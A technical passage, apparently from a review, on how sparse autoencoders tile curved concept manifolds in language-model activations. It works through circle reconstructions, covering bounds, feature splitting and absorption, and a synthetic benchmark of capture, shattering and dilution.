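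These counts are upper limits, because some sets of features can never be active together. A ReLU SAE with $d$ features has $2^d$ conceivable sets and one flat boundary per feature. In $n$-dimensional space, $d$ flat boundaries create at most $\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{d}{i}$ cells, a standard bound that *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) also uses. For the three-atom example in the plane, the bound is $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$, one fewer than the eight conceivable sets. The actual number is six, because all three boundaries pass through the origin. For 32,768 ReLU features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is roughly $2^{17{,}800}$ cells, compared with $2^{32{,}768}$ conceivable sets.

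A ReLU feature's receptive field is a half-space in activation space, but the part of the manifold inside it may not be a single connected patch. If the feature fires on only part of a circle, that part is a single arc. A helix, however, can enter and leave the same half-space once per turn, so one feature may fire on many separate stretches of the curve.

### Rebuilding a circle

The unit circle is simple enough to show how the number of active features changes what the pieces have to do. Suppose first that only one feature may be active. Place $N$ atoms of length 1 evenly around the circle, and let the encoder score each by its dot product with the input. If a point is at angle $\theta$ from the nearest atom, that atom's score is $\cos\theta$ and the SAE returns $\cos\theta$ times the atom. The part that is missing has length $\sin\theta$. The worst points are halfway between two atoms,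 where $\theta = \pi/N$, so the largest error is

$$\sin(\pi/N).$$

The error is 0.38 with 8 atoms and 0.20 with 16. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 32 atoms, and reducing it to 0.01 takes at least 315, so ten times the accuracy requires about ten times as many atoms. On the surface of a sphere, where atoms have to cover two dimensions, it would require about a hundred times as many.

The 32-atom SAE divides the circle into 32 equal cells and collapses each one onto a ray from the centre. Its output is therefore 32 short dashes that point outwards, each running from radius 0.995 to 1, which don't look much like a circle or even a polygon.

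With two active features, atoms that point right, up, left and down can reconstruct the circle exactly, as shown earlier. The point at 200 degrees is about $(-0.94, -0.34)$, so its code has 0.94 for left, 0.34 for down and zero for the other two. Here the two kinds of patch differ, because the cells are the four quarter circles between neighbouring atoms, while the receptive fields are four half circles, each of which overlaps two others. In a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ and the same atoms, there are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ possible pairs of active features, but left and right can never have the two highest scores together, and neither can up and down, so only four cells exist.

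The SAE is formally piecewise affine, but all four cells have the same affine map, the identity. The number of cells is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear an SAE is.

A set of atoms can allow a reconstruction that the encoder can't produce. For example, if three atoms are spaced 120 degrees apart, every point of the plane is a non-negative combination of two of them, but an SAE with at most two features active can't find these combinations. On one side of atom 1 its partner is atom 2, and on the other side its partner is atom 3. The correct strength for atom 1 follows a different linear rule on each side, but the encoder applies one rule to the whole receptive field. The four-atom solution avoids this problem because the two partners of each atom point in opposite directions, which makes the two rules the same.

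Trained SAEs seem to learn something like the four-atom solution under some conditions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic points that varied in both direction and distance from the origin. The loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, which fits a solution with one atom for the positive direction and one for the negative direction of each axis. They did not establish whether activations in real models behave the same way. For points at a fixed distance from the origin, the sparsity penalty can still favour many more atoms.

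### Shared atoms or fresh axes

An SAE is one of several ways to reconstruct data piece by piece, and we can see what it gives up by comparing it with two older techniques. The first is $k$-means clustering, which divides the data among $k$ centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Used as an autoencoder, it replaces each point with the nearest centre, so the output is constant across the region nearest each centre.

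The second is local PCA. Suppose we fix some regions and may choose any affine map on each, at a price of $\lambda$ per point for every direction the map uses. Budd and colleagues show that the best map on a region keeps the average $\bar{x}$ of its points and projects the rest onto the region's own leading principal components $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_r$:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \big(\xi_\ell \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\, \xi_\ell .$$

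A component is worth keeping if the variance along it exceeds $\lambda$, so the number of components can vary with the local intrinsic dimension of the data.

The circle again gives a concrete comparison. Cut it into eight equal arcs and allow one number per point besides the choice of arc:

| Method | Output on each arc | Largest error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$-means | one point | 0.386 | 0.0504 |
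| SAE, one active atom | short dash pointing outwards | 0.383 | 0.0498 |
| Local PCA, one component | segment parallel to the tangent | 0.051 | 0.0005 |

With one active atom, the SAE is barely better than $k$-means because its one free direction points away from the circle. Local PCA's free direction runs along the circle, and its mean squared error is about a hundred times smaller. The variance on each arc is 0.0498 along the tangent and 0.0005 across it, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ local PCA would keep one component, which matches the circle's intrinsic dimension. The comparison slightly favors local PCA because it stores an average and an axis for each arc, sixteen vectors in total, while the SAE stores eight.

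Budd and colleagues found the same order in a small experiment with 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. The TopK SAE consistently had a lower mean squared error than $k$-means and a higher one than local PCA with one component.

In return for the lost accuracy, an SAE gets code entries that can be compared across cells. In local PCA, the first code entry is a distance along one axis in one region and along an unrelated axis in the next. In an SAE, entry 500 always multiplies atom 500, so a label for that entry can at least be about one thing. Sharing also makes the number of cells affordable, since nobody could store separate axes for anything close to $10^{200}$ cells. (Mixtures of factor analyzers, a probabilistic relative of local PCA, keep separate axes and use far fewer regions.)

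Budd and colleagues also describe SAE codes as monosemantic, meaning that each entry stands for a single concept, but their theorem doesn't show this. An entry that always multiplies the same atom can still fire for several unrelated concepts, or for only part of a longer scale.

A second limitation of TopK SAEs is that they use exactly $K$ features at every point, whereas local PCA would use one component for a curve and two for a surface. Hindupur and colleagues point out that TopK cannot adapt to concepts of different dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can activate more features for some concepts than for others.

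### Several manifolds at once

So far the activation has been a single point on a single shape. For several concepts at once, Bhalla and colleagues use the sum of manifold points described earlier, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Its full form is

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $A$ is the set of active concepts, and the smooth map $f_i$ maps the manifold of concept $i$ into activation space. Each manifold fits in a flat space of $k_i$ dimensions, where $k_i$ is the manifold's embedding dimension. If the $k_i$ of all the concepts add up to more than the dimension of activation space, these flat spaces cannot all be independent, and the concepts are in superposition.

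For a sentence about a cold Monday, $x$ might be a point on the temperature curve plus a point on the weekday circle plus contributions from grammar and topic. A cell of the full SAE then corresponds to a combination of pieces, one or more for each active concept, so changing the topic while the temperature stays the same will usually change the cell. This is a good reason to think of a patch of one concept as a receptive field, or as a cell within the group of features that represent that concept.

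Addition also explains how a dictionary of moderate size can cover many combinations. Suppose three concepts are active and each needs 32 pieces, which gives $32^3 = 32{,}768$ combinations. An SAE that handles the concepts separately needs only $3 \times 32 = 96$ atoms, because it can add one piece from each.

### How older methods differ

Covering a curved surface with flat pieces is at least as old as locally linear embedding, which Sam Roweis and Lawrence Saul introduced in 2000. This method approximates each data point as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, with weights that add up to one. It then finds low-dimensional coordinates for the points so that the same weights still approximately reconstruct each point from its neighbours. The flat pieces are the small neighbourhoods, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method does not learn a dictionary.

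Local coordinate coding, which Yu, Zhang and Gong proposed in 2009, replaces the neighbours with a learned set of anchor points $v$. A point $x$ gets weights $\gamma_v$ that sum to one, and its approximation is $\bar{x} = \sum_v \gamma_v v$. The method comes with an error bound for any smooth function $f$ of the data. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and differs from its tangent plane by at most $C$ times the squared distance, then

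$$\Big| f(x) - \sum_v \gamma_v f(v) \Big| \;\le\; L\,\|x - \bar{x}\| \;+\; C \sum_v |\gamma_v|\, \|v - \bar{x}\|^2 .$$

The first term is the error from replacing $x$ with $\bar{x}$. The second comes from comparing $f$ at the anchors with its tangent plane at $\bar{x}$. The linear parts cancel because the weighted offsets $v - \bar{x}$ sum to zero, leaving only the curvature. So a linear function of the weights can approximate $f$ if the anchors are close to the point.

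With $N$ anchors on the circle, each neighbouring pair rebuilds the points between them with a straight chord, and the largest error is $1 - \cos(\pi/N)$. Seven anchors bring this below 0.1, while an SAE with one active atom needs 32. The error falls roughly as $1/N^2$, compared with $1/N$ for the one-atom SAE. This bound doesn't apply to SAEs, because the strengths in an SAE's code need not sum to one and the usual penalty depends on how large they are, not on how far the atoms are from the point.

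Sparse subspace clustering (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2013) assumes that the data lie in several flat subspaces. It writes each data point as a combination of a few others, which should come from the same subspace, and then groups the points by which ones appear in each other's combinations. The sparse manifold transform (Chen, Paiton and Olshausen, 2018) is closer to an SAE. It starts with an ordinary sparse code, treats the atoms as landmarks on a manifold, and learns a linear map that places related atoms near each other.

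Bhalla and colleagues argue that all of these methods share one assumption, which they write as $x_j = U_{\ell(j)} z_j + \varepsilon_j$. Each data point $j$ has a single label $\ell(j)$, which selects one subspace or manifold, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. The sparse manifold transform fits this description least well, since a sparse code can already add several atoms for one input. The other three clearly differ from the additive model, under which a data point for a cold Monday has no single label. Its neighbours in activation space have to match it in temperature, weekday and everything else at once, so grouping data points would not separate these concepts. Under the additive model, the atoms have to be grouped instead.

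The same argument is a reason not to build an SAE out of anchor points, or landmarks, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if two manifolds lie in perpendicular subspaces and both are always active, landmarks that cover the sums of their points cannot lie near either manifold. For two unit circles in perpendicular planes, every landmark that sits on a sum is at distance 1 from both circles. Each landmark stands for a joint setting such as "cold and Monday", and averaging two of them changes both concepts together. Atoms that add freely don't have this problem, because the atoms for temperature can contribute the same amount whatever the day is. The proof shows only that an SAE can separate the concepts this way, and training may still produce atoms that mix them.

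## Why does training divide one curved concept among many features?

Four atoms can rebuild a circle exactly, so an SAE doesn't need dozens of features to represent a circular concept. Training can still divide the concept among that many, because of either a limit on how many atoms may fire at once (in TopK SAEs) or an $\ell_1$ penalty on their total strength (in ReLU SAEs). Training also divides concepts that involve no curvature, so a cluster of related features is not by itself a sign of a manifold.

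### A limit on active atoms

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many atoms a concept needs if only $k$ of them may fire for it at once. The concept's values fill $d_i$ dimensions and lie at a fixed distance $t$ from the origin. The $k$-sparse covering number $L_i^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of atoms for which every value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the flat space that some $k$ of them span. If $k$ is at least $d_i$, then $d_i$ perpendicular atoms are enough and the error is zero. If $k$ is smaller, then for small $\varepsilon$

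$$L_i^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares areas on the unit sphere in $d_i$ dimensions. The points within $\varepsilon$ of one $k$-dimensional flat space form a band whose area shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d_i-k}$. With $N$ atoms there are at most about $N^k$ such flat spaces, so the bands can cover a fixed area only if $N^k \varepsilon^{d_i-k}$ stays above some constant. This means $N$ must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-(d_i-k)/k}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

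With one active atom, the exponent is 1 for a concept that fills two dimensions and 2 for one that fills three. The table compares the unit circle's counts from earlier with those for a unit sphere, again without negative strengths. (The bound itself allows negative strengths, which roughly halves the counts for one active atom.)

| | Exponent for $k=1$ | Atoms for error 0.1 | Atoms for error 0.01 | Atoms for zero error if $k = d_i$ |
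|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle ($d_i = 2$) | 1 | 32 | 315 | 4 |
| Sphere ($d_i = 3$) | 2 | about 400 or more | about 40,000 or more | 6 |

With two active atoms on the sphere, the exponent falls to 1/2, so ten times the accuracy requires only about three times as many atoms. With three active atoms, the number required no longer grows with accuracy.

The bound assumes what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. Around at least one direction, the concept must take every value within some angle, so that it fills a small patch of the sphere. A full circle in a plane satisfies this assumption, but seven separate weekdays don't, and seven atoms reproduce them exactly with one active at a time. A thin curve that winds through three or more dimensions doesn't satisfy it either. If the theorem applied to the six-dimensional character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would give an exponent of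 5. But a curve of length $\ell$ on the unit sphere needs only about $\ell/2\varepsilon$ atoms, however many dimensions it passes through. The bound therefore overstates how many atoms are needed for most of the concept manifolds that researchers have described, which are curves.

It is also unclear how often $k$ is too small. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B had at least 64 active atoms per token, and a circle needs two. The SAEs have no separate limit for each concept, so a shortage has to come from concepts in the same activation competing for atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi produced such a shortage with synthetic activations, each the sum of four of 256 concepts, plus noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and counted how many atoms supplied 90% of the SAE's contribution to each concept.

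| Dimensions the concept fills | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms per concept, $K = 64$ | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Atoms per concept, $K = 32$ | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

In this experiment, a lower limit on active atoms fragmented the largest concepts but hardly changed the smaller ones. With 64 active atoms, the SAE used about two atoms per dimension, as in the four-atom circle. With 32, or eight per concept on average, it spread the 16-dimensional concepts over hundreds of atoms, and the share of variance it explained within those concepts fell from 92.6% to 47.1%.

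The pressure to divide a concept might still apply to small concepts, but more weakly. If a TopK SAE represents each point on a circle with one active atom instead of two, it can use the other for a different concept, which could be worth a small error on the circle. The covering bound does not account for this tradeoff.

### A price on strength

The $\ell_1$ penalty favours extra atoms even when the budget is generous. If $N$ atoms of length 1 are spaced evenly around the unit circle, each point can be rebuilt exactly from the two atoms nearest to it. A point that lies on an atom needs a total strength of 1. A point halfway between two atoms is at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each, so both need a strength $a$ with $2a\cos(\pi/N) = 1$, and the total is $1/\cos(\pi/N)$. Averaged over the circle, the total is $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$, which falls toward 1 as $N$ grows.

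| Atoms | Highest total strength | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

The total strength can't fall below 1, because atoms of length 1 with a smaller total strength can't add up to a vector of length 1. Each doubling of the number of atoms cuts the excess over 1 to roughly a quarter, so adding atoms keeps lowering the total, but by less each time.

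Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. They start with $d_i$ perpendicular atoms that span the concept's space, and with values spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$ in that space. Their loss halves the error term, so the penalty lowers every strength by $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each atom. In the plane, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the point $(0.71, 0.71)$ gets strengths of about 0.61 each and a loss of 0.131. The leftover error is $(0.1, 0.1)$, which points along the diagonal and has length 0.141. Giving a diagonal atom a little strength therefore reduces the error term at a rate of 0.141, while the penalty rises at a rate of only 0.1. With that atom alone, at strength 0.9, the loss is 0.095.

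The same argument works for any new direction in the space that isn't parallel to one of the original atoms, provided $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d_i}$. If $c$ lists the new atom's coordinates along the original atoms, the average loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1 - 1\big)^2 \Pr(\mathcal{U}_c) ,$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the coordinates' sizes and $\mathcal{U}_c$ is the set of inputs on which every original atom is active and the signs match those of $c$. They also show that a dictionary made of the original atoms plus exact duplicates is not a local minimum, because turning a duplicate by any small angle towards the diagonal lowers the loss.

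These results apply to the best possible code for each input, which may include negative strengths. A trained ReLU encoder is less flexible, and with eight atoms it can't produce the exact two-neighbour codes that the table is based on. Dalili and Mahdavi also state that the results do not cover TopK. On a single circle with $K = 2$, four atoms are enough to reduce a TopK SAE's loss to zero, so adding more can't lower it further.

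### Common concepts against rare ones

To check whether actual training behaves this way, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty on points from a circle, using 4, 8 and 24 features. With more features, each one fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly. An SAE could use dozens of features on the circle before the loss levelled off.

Their worry was that a large SAE might spend its features on a few common manifolds and never learn rarer concepts. They modelled training as a problem of allocation. Concept $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ features, and training minimises

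$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N ,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on concept $i$. If every concept is a simple on-or-off direction, one feature removes all the loss that can be removed, and the SAE learns the $N$ most common concepts. A manifold's loss may instead fall gradually. Suppose that $L_i(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$ and that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more feature helps equally everywhere, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$.

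If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts the SAE learns grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and common manifolds take up most of the new features. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, a dictionary ten times larger would learn only about five times as many concepts, and the most common concept would take up about a third of all features. In a simulation where one concept was a very common manifold and the rest were on-or-off, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

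A plain circle would take up far fewer atoms. According to the table, the loss that further atoms could still remove shrinks as $1/N^2$, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a circle a thousand times as common as the rarest on-or-off concept in the dictionary would get about nine atoms, and one a million times as common would get about ninety. This would divide the circle into pieces without using up the dictionary. Higher-dimensional spheres are more likely to use it up. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at roughly 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, which could take up at least 10,000 features without the loss levelling off.

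They leave open whether real SAEs are in the bad regime, because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes of their manifolds. To estimate $\alpha$ roughly, they ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs (Google DeepMind's public SAEs for its Gemma 2 models) by how often they fire. The frequencies fell with slopes of 0.57 and 0.74, from which they inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the slope in their formula is $1 + \alpha$, so a slope below 1 makes $\alpha$ negative. Taken literally, the measurement is evidence against the bad regime, although they also warn that feature frequencies may not match concept frequencies.

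Their strongest argument against the bad regime is that the loss soon levels off, as described earlier, if points also vary in distance from the origin. This is probably because a ReLU feature's receptive field is a half-space. A threshold that limits the feature to 45 degrees on either side of its atom at radius 1 lets it fire out to 69 degrees at radius 2 and stops it from firing at all at radius 0.5, so the feature can't cover the same narrow arc at every radius. A TopK feature can, because it fires when its score is among the k highest, and a change of radius scales all the scores by the same factor. The argument may therefore not apply to TopK SAEs.

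Michaud and colleagues also looked for atoms that point in nearly the same direction, which an SAE should have if its atoms densely cover a low-dimensional manifold. They found few in Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they inspected, the neighbour never fired. This is good evidence against thousands of features on one circle, but not against a dozen, because even 16 atoms evenly spaced around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.92 to their neighbours.

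### Splitting and absorption

Researchers had seen one concept divide among several features before anyone connected this with manifolds. Bricken and colleagues named it feature splitting, where several more specific features in a larger dictionary replace a single feature in a smaller one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A is for Absorption*. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to find and describe.

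Chanin and colleagues were more concerned about a variant they call feature absorption. In another Gemma Scope SAE, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S", and it fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Feature 1085 fires on variants of "short" instead. Its atom has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, but it fires about five times as strongly on those tokens as feature 6510 does on other words, so it supplies a similar amount of that direction. Deleting feature 1085 sharply reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its atom, deleting the feature no longer had a significant effect.

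Training can divide a concept among features even without curvature, as a toy experiment shows. An SAE with four features was trained on data built from four perpendicular concept directions, each either absent or present at strength 1. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. In a second version, concept B occurred only when concept A did, just as the word "short" always comes with the property "starts with S". The feature for A then stopped firing whenever B was present, and the atom for B became the sum of the A and B directions.

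Training produces absorption because it lowers the penalty. In the toy data, A occurs alone in 20% of activations and together with B in 5%. With separate features, the average total strength is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$. After absorption, a single feature represents the pair and the average falls to 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases. This calculation assumes the combined atom can be longer than the others. If every atom must have length 1, the pair needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30.

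That $\sqrt{2}$ is the same reduction as on the circle, where a diagonal atom replaces two perpendicular ones. In both cases the penalty favours an atom that points in a direction where activations are common. On the circle these directions form a continuous arc, and in the hierarchy there is only one, the sum of A and B. The concepts don't have to form a hierarchy either. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes features for combinations such as "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", although neither concept implies the other.

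*C²R* (2026) traces splitting and absorption to a more general cause, which is that sparsity objectives score each activation separately. Nothing in the loss rewards using the same feature for the same concept on different inputs. The same is true of a circle, where no term in the loss links the atoms that fire at 10 degrees to those that fire at 200. This account describes what the objective lacks in both cases, so it mostly complements the explanation from hierarchy.

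Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and TopK SAEs they trained on a small Llama model. It became more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries, and Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature still fires weakly. However, *A is for Absorption* covers only first letters, and spelling may be unusual because a token fully determines its first letter.

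### Curvature or hierarchy?

A manifold and a category with subtypes both produce many specific features, so we cannot tell them apart by counting features. For example, the growing number of base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found would fit either one.

The arrangement of the atoms is more informative. Suppose a parent concept has direction $p$ and its children add perpendicular directions $c_1, c_2, \dots$. If each child's atom absorbs the parent, the atoms are multiples of $p + c_i$. When the children's directions have equal lengths, every pair of these atoms is equally similar, because the atoms share only $p$. Along a curve, neighbouring atoms are more similar than distant ones, and the features fire in a fixed order, with neighbours overlapping. A hierarchy may also leave a general feature with gaps, like the one for "starts with S", whereas a circle has no counterpart to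 such a feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes this general feature as one more subcategory, meaning "none of the others".

Counting dimensions may help distinguish child features from atoms that tile a curve, but a modest ratio of atoms to dimensions doesn't rule out a manifold. Ten child features add ten directions, while ten atoms around a circle span only two. Real curves also ripple through extra dimensions, however, which lowers the ratio. The ten character-count features follow a curve that needs six dimensions, a ratio of 1.67. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the atoms of two published SAEs into clusters and compared each cluster's size with the number of dimensions that hold 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Atoms spread evenly over as many dimensions as there are atoms would already give about 1.25, so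 these clusters are only mildly redundant.

On this evidence, hierarchy explains "short", the two cases of the letter L and probably the apostrophe features that Cunningham and colleagues found, which differ by context and have no natural order. Curvature adds nothing to these explanations. The character-count features are the clearest case for curvature, because their ranges overlap and follow numerical order, which a list of subcategories would not predict.

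Weekdays are less clear. Their activations form a circle that the model uses, but a hierarchy in which Monday to Sunday are seven children of "weekday" would also produce one feature per day. The cold and heat features in Llama-3.1-8B are ambiguous for the same reason, since they could be two children of "weather" or two ends of one scale. Only a curve would require other features for the temperatures in between, such as 60 degrees, that take over from each other in order.

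## How do trained sparse autoencoders cover a curved concept?

An SAE could represent temperature with a few atoms that all contribute at every temperature, or with many atoms that are each active over a different part of the scale. On synthetic data, which of these it learns depends on how many atoms may be active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found many features with overlapping ranges and no small group that accounts for a whole concept, though their method of measurement may explain part of this result.

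### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues classify an SAE's treatment of a manifold by the atoms it uses across the whole shape. Let $k$ be the manifold's embedding dimension. The SAE captures the manifold at precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed group $G$ of $k$ atoms is enough for every point $x$ on it:

$$\Big\| x - b - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength the SAE's own code gives atom $i$, and $b$ is a fixed offset. For a circle, capture means that the same two atoms reconstruct every point.

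If no such group exists, the SAE tiles the manifold. Under shattering, the receptive fields barely overlap, so moving along the curve turns one atom off and the next one on. The number of atoms then grows with the length of the curve or the area of the surface, regardless of $k$. Under dilution, several atoms fire at each point, so each stretch is represented several times over, and the set of active atoms changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is often about ten times $k$. Goodfire describes dilution as conceptually between the other two because nearby points share some features.

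Bhalla and colleagues also give a version of these definitions that depends only on which features fire together. They fit an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which assigns each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if one feature makes the other more likely to fire when all the remaining features are held fixed, and negative if it makes the other less likely to fire. The average sign of the couplings within a group, from −1 to +1, then separates the three cases:

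| | Atoms in the group | Average sign of the couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about $k$ | close to +1 |
| Shattering | many more than $k$ | close to −1 |
| Dilution | many more than $k$ | in between |

No SAE can capture a circle centred on its offset, however well it is trained, because the definition of capture allows only two atoms for a circle and strengths in an SAE's code are never negative. Two such atoms can only reach the wedge between them, which has its tip at the offset and so cannot surround it. The four-atom solution from earlier rebuilds the circle exactly, but it uses twice as many atoms as the definition allows, and each is active on only half of the circle. Its four neighbouring pairs often fire together and its two opposite pairs never do, so the average sign should be about $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. By these criteria, the solution looks more like dilution than capture, even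 though it is exact and compact.

### A guarantee for an idealised encoder

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from accurate reconstruction if the atoms are far enough apart and the code comes from a suitable algorithm. Suppose that a manifold lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, and that some $k$ atoms of the dictionary span exactly that space. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary. If

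$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the reconstruction error is at most $\delta$ everywhere on the manifold, then those $k$ atoms capture it at a precision proportional to $\delta$. The limit on $\mu$ is 1/3 for a circle, 1/5 for a helix and 1/7 for a manifold with $k = 4$. At 1/7, the lines through any two atoms have to meet at an angle of at least 82 degrees or so.

The theorem concerns codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code one atom at a time. It picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, refits the strengths of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats. The condition on $\mu$ ensures that it picks the right atoms. Suppose a point is a combination of $k$ correct atoms, and the largest strength has size $a$. The atom with that strength has a dot product with the point of size at least $a(1 - (k-1)\mu)$, since each of the other $k-1$ atoms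 can cancel at most $a\mu$. An incorrect atom's dot product with the point has size at most $ak\mu$, since each of the $k$ correct atoms contributes at most $a\mu$. The algorithm therefore always picks a correct atom if $1 - (k-1)\mu > k\mu$, which is the same as $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.

Unlike matching pursuit, a trained encoder computes every score in a single pass, so it can't subtract what it has already reconstructed, and it can't assign negative strengths. Accurate reconstruction wouldn't guarantee the same code either, because a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions usually offers many codes for the same point. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary would allow, but leaves open whether the SAE's own encoder would achieve it.

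Trained dictionaries are also unlikely to meet the condition. A dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs, and a single pair with high absolute cosine similarity breaks the condition. Even the four-atom circle breaks it, because opposite atoms have an absolute cosine similarity of 1.

### A benchmark with known shapes

Nobody knows the true manifolds in a real model, so Bhalla and colleagues first built synthetic activations from known shapes. They used six variants of each of eight types, for a total of 48 manifolds: line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, helices, Möbius strips (bands with a half twist), Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral) and tori (doughnut surfaces). They placed each manifold in its own randomly oriented flat subspace of a 128-dimensional space and centred it. They also scaled the manifolds to the same average size, because otherwise a large Swiss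 roll would dominate the loss and a small circle would look like noise. Each synthetic activation was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

Two details make this benchmark easier than it sounds. First, the six circles differ only in radius, so after rescaling they are the same circle in six different planes. The same is true of the spheres, disks and segments, so half of the 48 manifolds are copies of four shapes. Second, the embedding dimensions (1 for a segment, 2 for a circle or disk, 4 for a torus and 3 for the rest) add up to 126 over all 48 manifolds. The space has 128 dimensions, so although the manifolds overlap, they aren't quite in superposition as defined earlier.

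Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs on two million of these activations. Each SAE had 512 atoms and a different value of $K$ between 3 and 25. They scored each SAE on a million new activations in three ways.

Restricted $R^2$ tests for capture. For a given manifold, a greedy procedure picks the atom whose direction accounts for the most variance in the manifold's true contribution, removes that direction from the contribution, and repeats until it has $n$ atoms. The SAE's code then keeps only those atoms, and the decoder rebuilds the contribution from them:

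$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \|m^{(j)} - \hat{m}^{(j)}\|^2}{\sum_j \|m^{(j)} - \bar{m}\|^2} ,$$

where $m^{(j)}$ is the true contribution to activation $j$, $\hat{m}^{(j)}$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution. A value near 1 with $n = k$ atoms indicates capture.

A manifold's support size is the number of atoms that fire on at least 10% of the activations containing it, ignoring very weak firings. Any other manifold is present in only 3/47, or about 6%, of those activations, so the threshold excludes most atoms that belong to other manifolds.

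Receptive-field spread is the average distance between two points on which an atom fires, divided by the average distance between any two points on the manifold. The score for a manifold is the median spread of the atoms in its support. It is close to 0 if each atom fires on a tight cluster, and 1 if each atom fires everywhere.

Simple arrangements on a unit circle, with no other manifolds present, illustrate the three scales. In the rows with equal arcs, only one atom is active at each point.

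| Arrangement | Restricted $R^2$ with two atoms | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 perpendicular atoms, negative strengths allowed | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 atoms, each firing on a half circle | 0.50 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 8 atoms on equal arcs | 0.24 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 32 atoms on equal arcs | 0.06 | 0 | no atoms to average |

The last row shows that the support size can miss fine shattering, because each of the 32 atoms fires on about 3% of the circle, below the 10% threshold. Restricted $R^2$ has a different problem with the four-atom solution. Once the procedure has picked the atoms for right and up, no variance remains in the plane, so adding the atoms for left and down brings no improvement. The score can stay at 0.50 for a perfect reconstruction, even if $n$ rises to 4. It may therefore understate how compactly an SAE represents a manifold that surrounds the offset, as all the centred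 circles and spheres in this benchmark do.

As $K$ rises, the SAEs pass through all three regimes. With very few active atoms they tile the manifold (shattering), in the middle range they come closest to capture, and with many active atoms they dilute, as redundant atoms accumulate on each manifold. This order differs from the conceptual one, in which dilution lies between shattering and capture.

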